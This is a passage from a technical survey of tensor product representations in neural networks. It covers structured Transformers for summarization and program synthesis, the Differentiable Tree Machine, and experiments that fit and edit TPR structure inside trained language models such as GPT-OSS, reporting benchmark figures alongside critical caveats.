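The original TP-Transformer, which worked for mathematics, did badly at summarizing. Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021), in *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, trained it on four collections of articles, and it came last of three models on every one. Their own version, which blends each role from a learned list of 50 vectors as TPRN did, beat the ordinary Transformer on three collections and roughly tied on the fourth, so the choice of roles mattered more than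 whether a model used binding. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, the new version had a ROUGE-1 score, which measures overlap with the words of a human summary, of 35.84, compared with 34.46 for the ordinary Transformer and 32.01 for the original TP-Transformer. Human judges preferred the new version's summaries of how-to articles by 59 votes to 43, but split 52 to 48 on the BBC articles.

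### TP-N2F and programs made of tuples

TP-N2F reads a problem in English and writes a program that solves it. *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which subtracting 20 from 60 percent of a number leaves 88, and the task is to find the number. The program is (add, n0, n2), (divide, n1, const100), (divide, #0, #1). Here n0, n1 and n2 are the numbers in the order the problem mentions them (20, 60 and 88), and #0 and #1 are the results of the first two commands. The program divides 108 by 0.6 to get 180.

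The encoder works much like TPRN, but it also sums the word bindings into a single TPR of the whole problem. A feed-forward network turns that TPR into the starting state of the decoder, which writes the program.

Most earlier systems wrote programs one symbol at a time. The TP-N2F decoder instead produces a three-dimensional grid of numbers, **H**, for each command, and reads the whole command from it. For an operation with vector **r** and arguments $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2$, the grid should have the form

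$$\mathbf{H}=\mathbf{a}_1\otimes\mathbf{r}\otimes\mathbf{p}_1+\mathbf{a}_2\otimes\mathbf{r}\otimes\mathbf{p}_2$$

where $\mathbf{p}_1$ and $\mathbf{p}_2$ stand for "first argument" and "second argument". The role of n0 in the example is thus "first argument of add", which is itself a binding of two vectors. Unbinding takes two steps. Multiplying **H** by the unbinding vector for the first position leaves $\mathbf{a}_1\otimes\mathbf{r}$, and multiplying that by the unbinding vector for the operation leaves $\mathbf{a}_1$. A third argument would add one more term to the sum but would not make the grid any larger. In the encoding that Smolensky and colleagues used for the bAbI stories, every extra argument multiplied the size.

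Like the captioning network TPGN, the decoder doesn't have to store a TPR. Chen and colleagues prove that if unbinding returns the correct command, **H** must equal the TPR above plus a remainder that unbinding cancels. The proof offers limited reassurance, because any grid that gives the right output meets this condition, however the network arrived at it.

Smolensky and his colleagues tested TP-N2F on MathQA, a set of about 37,000 math word problems. It reproduced the reference program exactly in 71.89% of cases, compared with 59.4% for the earlier published system, an LSTM. When they tuned that LSTM themselves, it reached 66.97%, so more than half of the reported improvement could be achieved without tensor product representations. TP-N2F's lead over the tuned LSTM was smaller on final answers, with 55.95% correct compared with 54.0%. MathQA is also a noisy test, because about 30% of its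 reference programs give the wrong answer when run.

AlgoLisp is a set of programming problems with solutions in Lisp. After faulty problems were removed, 93.48% of TP-N2F's programs passed all their tests, compared with 77% for an LSTM. Chen and colleagues also list the strongest competitor, SAPS, which starts with a pre-trained tree decoder and scored 92.98%, half a point below TP-N2F.

The AlgoLisp results include better evidence for the design. An LSTM encoder with the TPR decoder scored 84.44%, a TPR encoder with an LSTM decoder scored 77.67%, and the two TPR parts together scored 93.48%. The TPR decoder clearly helps, and it helps more with a matching encoder. Part of its advantage may come simply from outputting a whole command at once and choosing operations and arguments from separate lists. A decoder that did the same without tensor products would have been a useful comparison.

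### Copying five digits

Tests on programs and summaries involve many abilities, so a low score could have many causes. For their 2022 overview, Smolensky and colleagues tested compositional generalization alone. Their network read five digits, encoded them and wrote them out again. They withheld from training every sequence in which a digit matched its position, such as 3, 9, 7, 4, 7, which has a 4 in fourth place. This rule excluded 40,951 of the 100,000 possible sequences. To copy those, the network had to combine a digit and a position that it had seen separately but never together.

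The researchers trained 100 copies each of an LSTM, a Transformer and a TP-Transformer and counted how many could copy every possible sequence. None of the LSTMs could, but about a third of the Transformers and over two thirds of the TP-Transformers could. The LSTMs tended to swap neighbouring digits, which avoided the forbidden pairing, turning 3, 9, 7, 4, 7 into 3, 9, 4, 7, 7. According to Smolensky's slides, *The Challenge of Compositionality for AI*, the TP-Transformer reached 100% on the withheld type with 700 training examples, while the Transformer was at about 90% with 1,500.

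The overview calls the Transformer "first-generation" neurocompositional computing and the TP-Transformer "second-generation", based on how fully each design combines the principles of continuity and compositionality. First-generation networks, which also include the convolutional networks used for images, have some compositional structure in how data flows through them. Second-generation networks store that structure explicitly as TPRs. The labels do not rank ability or give a historical order, since TPRN counts as second-generation and appeared in the same year as the Transformer.

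Copying closely resembles Marcus's test with even and odd binary numbers, which a simple network failed. The ordinary Transformer already does well by that standard. Smolensky and colleagues report that neither it nor the TP-Transformer had much trouble with the withheld sequences, so the gap between a third and two thirds is in how many networks learned to copy perfectly. Nearly a third of the TP-Transformers did not. The result is decent evidence that binding makes an exact rule easier to learn from few examples. But the right roles are obvious in this task, since they are the five positions. For an English sentence, the network would have to discover the roles, and the copying task doesn't test whether it can.

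### The size objection and compression

All these systems use shallow structures. The best-known objection to TPRs is that deep structures need large encodings, because each level of nesting multiplies the encoding's size by the length of a role vector. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) reports Marcus's estimate, in *The Algebraic Mind*, that a five-level structure needs around ten million nodes. Filler vectors of 100 numbers and role vectors of ten would give the same total, since 100 × 10⁵ is ten million.

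One reply is to compress, as the TP-Transformer does. Smolensky and colleagues note that many competing ways of binding vectors are TPRs compressed by a linear transformation. Chuma and colleagues think that compression sacrifices the main advantage of TPRs, exact recovery: "A representation that cannot be exactly taken apart was never composed; it was mixed." They are promoting their own memory design, which binds by exact binary operations, and they report no language results for it. Still, the Jay and Kay example shows that this loss does occur. It matters only if the network needs to recover the exact filler. The systems described so far don't show whether deep nesting requires that, because, according to Smolensky and colleagues, second-generation systems cannot yet place TPRs inside one another.

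### The Differentiable Tree Machine

Another response is to give each position in a tree its own role instead of multiplying level by level. A binary tree extending five steps below its root has 63 positions, so encoding it with fillers of 100 numbers each takes 6,300 numbers. Soulos, Hu and colleagues built the Differentiable Tree Machine on this encoding (*Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, 2023).

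The machine changes one tree into another with three operations borrowed from Lisp: take the left branch, take the right branch, or join two trees under a new root. Each operation is a fixed matrix. The matrix for taking the left branch moves every filler on that side up one level and erases the rest. At each step, a small Transformer chooses an operation and which trees in memory to apply it to, and the machine stores the result as a new tree. As in TPRN, these choices are blends during training, such as 70% of one operation and 30% of another. By the end of training they are nearly all-or-nothing, so a reader can follow the run as a program.

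One program the network learned inserts the words "was" and "by" to make a passive sentence, although no operation inserts words. The program makes each word by taking the missing branch of a tree, which gives an empty tree, and then joining two empty trees under a new root.

Soulos and colleagues tested the machine on four artificial tasks, three of which convert between sentences and logical forms. It scored 100% on those three, both with adjectives absent from training and with longer strings of adjectives in new tree positions. LSTMs and Transformers, both ordinary and tree-shaped, scored 0% on the new adjectives and at most 19% on the new structures. On the fourth task, which requires extracting a particular part of a tree, the machine scored 93% to 94%, and the best competing model scored 66% to 74%.

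When the researchers let the network learn the three matrices instead of supplying them, accuracy on new adjectives stayed at 99%, but accuracy on new structures fell to 35%. The TPR encoding seems to be enough for putting new words into known positions, but handling new positions also required operations that people had worked out in advance, much as they had for the bAbI program.

Size remained a problem because the number of positions still doubles with each level, so a tree of depth 20 has over two million. In *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024), Soulos, Conklin and colleagues therefore stored only the filled positions. Each gets a whole number whose binary digits give the path from the root. To take the left branch, the program keeps the even numbers and drops their last binary digit.

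On one of the earlier tasks, the new version matched the old one's perfect scores with about 1 million parameters instead of 72 million, and ran roughly 13 times faster. Most of the parameter reduction came from a better way of summarizing trees for the Transformer. Memory use fell from 12.3 to 9.7 gigabytes. Keeping only the 1,024 strongest positions in each tree reduced it to 1.8 gigabytes but lowered accuracy on new structures to 95%.

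The sparse version could also take on harder tasks, including some with trees so deep that the original could not fit a single example in memory. These are the best of five runs:

| Test | Transformer | Sparse tree machine |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs, new variable name | 3% | 61% |
| SCAN (commands to actions), new word | 0% | 99% |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 7% | 75% |
| SCAN, very different word combinations | 2% | 3% |
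| GeoQuery (questions to database queries), ordinary test | 88% | 73% |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 79% | 20% |

The advantage is largest for new words, as expected from an encoding that separates content from position. NQG, a hybrid in which a neural network learns a grammar, showed the opposite pattern on SCAN, scoring 0% on the new word and 100% on both longer sequences and different combinations. The tree machine lost to the Transformer on GeoQuery, the only one of these tests with questions in natural English. Soulos and colleagues point out that GeoQuery has only about 500 training examples and draw no firm conclusions from it. The tree machine's 75% on longer SCAN sequences also depended on a parser they had written for the output, and the score was 6% without it.

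## Tensor-product structure in ordinary networks

The systems described so far contain TPRs because Smolensky and his collaborators built them in. In 2018 they began to ask whether ordinary networks learn TPRs on their own. Ordinary networks were already doing well at language, so either they didn't need symbolic structure or they had learned some during training. If they had learned it, fillers and roles would be hidden in vectors that look like arbitrary lists of numbers.

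### Fitting a TPR and swapping it in

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, started with small recurrent networks that copy strings of up to six digits. Each network has an encoder, which compresses the digits into a single vector, and a decoder, which reproduces them from that vector alone. The vector must therefore record both which digits appeared and where.

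The researchers first guess a set of roles, such as "first", "second" and "third". A program then learns a vector for every digit and every role, along with a linear transformation $\mathbf{W}$ that turns the grid of a TPR into a vector of the right length. It adjusts them all until the result is as close as possible to the encoder's own vector $\mathbf{e}$:

$$\mathbf{e}\approx\mathbf{W}\Big(\sum_k\mathbf{f}_k\otimes\mathbf{r}_k\Big)+\mathbf{b}$$

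Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Finally, the researchers remove the encoder, give the fitted TPR to the decoder without further training, and measure the substitution accuracy, which is how often the output is still correct. The method is now called DISCOVER.

TPRs are rigid, so a good fit is not guaranteed. With left-to-right roles, changing the first digit from 3 to 5 must shift the vector by the same amount whatever the other digits are. Nothing in an ordinary network's design forces this.

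McCoy and colleagues trained networks on four tasks and tried six sets of roles on each. These are the substitution accuracies for four of the sets:

| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | Same role for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Interleave (first, last, second, ...) | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

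The best roles suit the task, since reversing a string depends on positions counted from the end and sorting doesn't depend on the original order. The sorting result also shows that the method can detect a lack of structure. The method failed on one design, a bidirectional copying network, but that network itself had copied only 83% of strings correctly.

In 2018, the evidence for learned TPRs was strong for toy problems but weak for natural language. McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs to four existing networks that encode English sentences. On three of four practical tests, giving every word the same role worked nearly as well as any other set of roles. On the fourth, judging whether one sentence follows from another, roles based on sentence structure preserved 76% of one network's predictions, compared with 58% when all words shared a role. No set of roles was a good fit for Skip-thought,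 another of the networks. They suggested that networks learn structure only when their training task requires it, and that the usual tasks for sentence encoders did not.

### From "jump twice" to "jump thrice"

Guessing the roles is practical for strings of digits but harder for commands with grammar. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) automated this step with a second network, ROLE. It learns to assign each word one of a set of initially meaningless roles, and learns the vectors at the same time. They applied it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, the task of turning commands into actions, and found a TPR that closely matched the network's encodings.

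They then used the TPR to edit those encodings. Given "jump twice", the network outputs JUMP JUMP. Its encoding should be approximately the sum of two bindings, so subtracting the binding for "twice" and adding one for "thrice" should produce the encoding of "jump thrice". With invented numbers, let jump be (1, 2), twice (3, 1) and thrice (2, 2), with roles (1, 0) for the first word and (0, 1) for the second:

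$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column, which holds "jump", stays the same. In the real network, $\mathbf{W}$ spreads each binding over the whole vector, so the edit changes every number by a precise amount. The decoder then outputs JUMP JUMP JUMP. In a longer example from Smolensky and colleagues' 2022 overview, five such swaps in an eight-word command changed the output from 13 actions to the correct 30.

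These edits are much better evidence than the earlier interpretations of TPRN and TPGN, in which researchers named roles but never changed one to see what happened. If the network had not used the structure that ROLE found, the edits would not have produced the predicted outputs.

Smolensky and colleagues also use the example to argue that more comprehensible encodings make AI more controllable, because people can perform "precision surgery" on encodings they can read. They write that the opacity of standard networks "severely limits our ability to control them" and makes problems such as toxic biases in the output harder to address.

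The SCAN edits support a narrower claim because they control only the network's representation of its input. Changing "twice" to "thrice" inside the network has the same effect as typing "thrice". To remove a bias, someone would first have to find the part of the network that carries it, and a bias may not be a filler in any role. The edited network was also an ordinary one, so the example shows the value of analyzing networks with TPRs but doesn't show that networks with built-in TPRs are easier to control.

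### Programming a Transformer by hand

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks like these. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) asked how a Transformer could manipulate symbols. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from an example in its prompt. Suppose the example turns B V D E into D E V B, and the new input is F G H V K L. The correct output is K L V F G H, because V separates two chunks that swap places. Knowledge of English doesn't help with this task because the letters have no meaning.

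For such tasks, the researchers wrote a symbolic program as a list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and built a compiler that turns each rule into the weights of one layer. Attention suits this well because matching queries against keys tests the condition, and the value it retrieves carries out the action. One rule finds any symbol in the new input, such as V, that also appeared in the example and gives it the label it had there. Later rules use the labels to write the answer. Each position stores its labels in a TPR whose roles are variables and whose fillers are their values.

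The compiled network made no errors on 4,000 test prompts. Three quarters of the prompts came from test sets that differed from the training data, and trained networks had performed poorly on those sets. Smolensky and colleagues also proved that the programming language can express any computable function.

This work shows what a Transformer can do, but only for a modified design. In the compiled network, attention picks one position instead of blending several, there are no feed-forward layers, and groups of layers can repeat. The researchers say their work addresses "computability, and not learnability", and note that trained Transformers perform the task with far fewer layers than the compiled network's 29, so they can't be running the same program with one rule per layer. To find out what trained networks do, researchers have to examine their vectors.

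### Seven language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, did this with DISCOVER in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (August 2026). They first repeated the small experiments on strings of letters with four network designs, two of them Transformers. Roles that combine both positions gave an average substitution accuracy above 99% in eleven of the twelve pairings of design and task, and 97.3% in the other.

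They then studied seven language models with public weights: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. The largest has 27 billion parameters. Like other Transformers, these models have a vector for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) rather than a single vector for the sentence. The researchers used the period's vector to represent the sentence, because these models process text from left to right and the period is the first token at which the whole sentence is available. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave the decoder a fitted TPR in place of the vector.

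For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with subject, verb and object as roles, the decoder reconstructed every sentence perfectly from the TPR. For lists of three to five nouns, it did about as well with the TPR as with the real vector. For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word position worked clearly better than roles based on syntax, even when the researchers trained decoders to output a grammatical analysis. The period therefore seems to store mainly word order.

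On those varied sentences, the decoder often did better with the TPR than with the vectors it had been trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder's accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model holds a noisy version of a TPR and that DISCOVER supplies a clean one. That is plausible, but DISCOVER also receives the correct words and positions as input, so its TPR can contain details that the language model had lost.

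The sentence experiments also leave open whether the language models themselves use this structure, because a newly trained decoder did the reading.

### Replacing and editing the vectors of GPT-OSS

To settle that, McCoy and colleagues replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and let the model produce the answer itself. They used six tasks in four areas: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences (active to passive, past to present, and statement to question). For each task, they replaced the vectors in all 25 layers for the part of the prompt that varied.

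The best roles were specific to the task, and each token's vector had to include the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "poet" holds five bindings. One of them binds the filler "spy" to a role that combines the position of "spy" as subject noun with the position of "poet" as object noun. With these roles, the model's accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below its normal level, which was 76% on syllogisms and at least 94% on the other tasks.

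The researchers then edited parts of the structure. In one of their examples, the input is "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". They subtract the binding of "clever" to the role of subject adjective and add its binding to the role of object adjective, in every vector that should contain it. GPT-OSS then behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They ran 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and 90.3% succeeded on average. Some of the results were:

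| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Most of these are above the average, so some of the other kinds must have done considerably worse.

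Replacing a word worked almost as well when the researchers edited only the vectors at that word, but moving a word worked much less well that way. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly at the word itself and spreads its position in the structure over the tokens that follow.

An edit that moves "clever" might change only the word's position in the sentence, not its grammatical role. To test this, the researchers compared two changes that both move "popular" from fifth word to eighth. One turns "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" into "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian". The other turns "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" into "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian". If only word order mattered, the edit for either pair would work on the other. For prepositional phrases like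 these, the edit from the other pair succeeded at most 7% of the time, while the correct edit succeeded at least 94% of the time. For relative clauses, the edit from the other pair succeeded up to 61% of the time, so word order seems to play some part there.

### Pairs that the fit had not seen

A close fit doesn't by itself show that a network binds fillers to roles. The network could instead store an unrelated vector for each pair, one for "doctor as subject" and another for "doctor as object". McCoy and colleagues built a network that does this with random vectors, and DISCOVER still fitted it well.

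They therefore withheld some pairs while training DISCOVER. The training data might include the letter C in other positions, and other letters in third position, but never C in third position. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, DISCOVER can work out the missing vector. It failed completely on the network with random vectors, as it should.

The researchers compared the results with a generous baseline. If a string contains three unfamiliar pairs, someone who knows everything else about it has three letters left to put in three places, and will guess the right arrangement one time in six. DISCOVER clearly beat this baseline for all seven language models, eleven of the twelve small networks and five of the six GPT-OSS tasks.

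Arithmetic was the exception among the GPT-OSS tasks, which is odd for such a rule-governed subject. On the examples the researchers used for tuning, accuracy with two unfamiliar pairs was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The successes also depended on a penalty that discourages DISCOVER from using more dimensions than it needs. For the sentence encodings of three language models, accuracy on the tuning examples was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. Without the penalty, DISCOVER can memorize each pair separately, so its failure isn't evidence that the language models lack tensor-product structure.

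### How much the fits explain

Substitution accuracy measures whether the substitution preserves the output. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, also measured how much of the variation in the vectors a TPR accounts for. It accounted for over 90% in three models designed to produce sentence embeddings (single vectors that summarize a sentence) and over 60% in three language models, including GPT-OSS.

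All their sentences followed the pattern "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible nouns and five verbs. Because only three words varied, whatever the TPR missed must come from those words too. It probably includes ways one word alters the encoding of another, which a sum of separate bindings can't express. The missing part may not affect behavior. In small recurrent networks, their TPRs explained about 94% of the variation, yet the decoder was right 99.97% of the time.

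Zhang and McCoy also show that TPRs would account for findings from other methods. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read one fact from a vector, such as the subject of a sentence. If the vector is a TPR, the probe is unbinding, and researchers can calculate a probe directly from the fitted TPR. Replacing "actor" with "chef" should also shift a TPR by the same amount in every sentence, which is consistent with earlier work on word analogies.

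Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. McCoy and colleagues cite outside work that points the same way, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, a May 2026 paper in which Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg read TPR-like information out of Transformers. Such probes can show that the information is present, but unlike DISCOVER, they don't test whether a TPR can replace the whole vector.

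The choice of roles is a more serious limitation. For GPT-OSS, the researchers used what they knew about each task to write rules that assigned every token a role, and the Python task alone required 3,771 roles. The number of roles can't explain the results by itself, because in the letter experiments a scheme with 729 roles, based on neighboring letters, always did worse than one with 21. But the prompts came from templates, and the GPT-OSS tasks used only words that the model treats as single tokens. Nobody could write such rules for an ordinary web page, and McCoy and colleagues expect that broader text will require a method that finds roles automatically, as ROLE did for SCAN.

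A good fit also doesn't identify the network's own mechanism. McCoy and colleagues say they don't claim that networks compute tensor products. DISCOVER would also fit the rival binding schemes that amount to compressed TPRs, so a good fit doesn't show which scheme a network uses. A trained model may also use something simpler. According to Smolensky and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that a language model links each person to their home by adding the same tag to both.

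Networks often struggle with new combinations of fillers and roles, which they should handle easily if they bind fillers to roles. McCoy and colleagues mention networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject and made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop compositional encodings only for combinations in its training data. Their test of unseen pairs can't rule this out, because they withheld those pairs from DISCOVER but not from the networks it analyzed.
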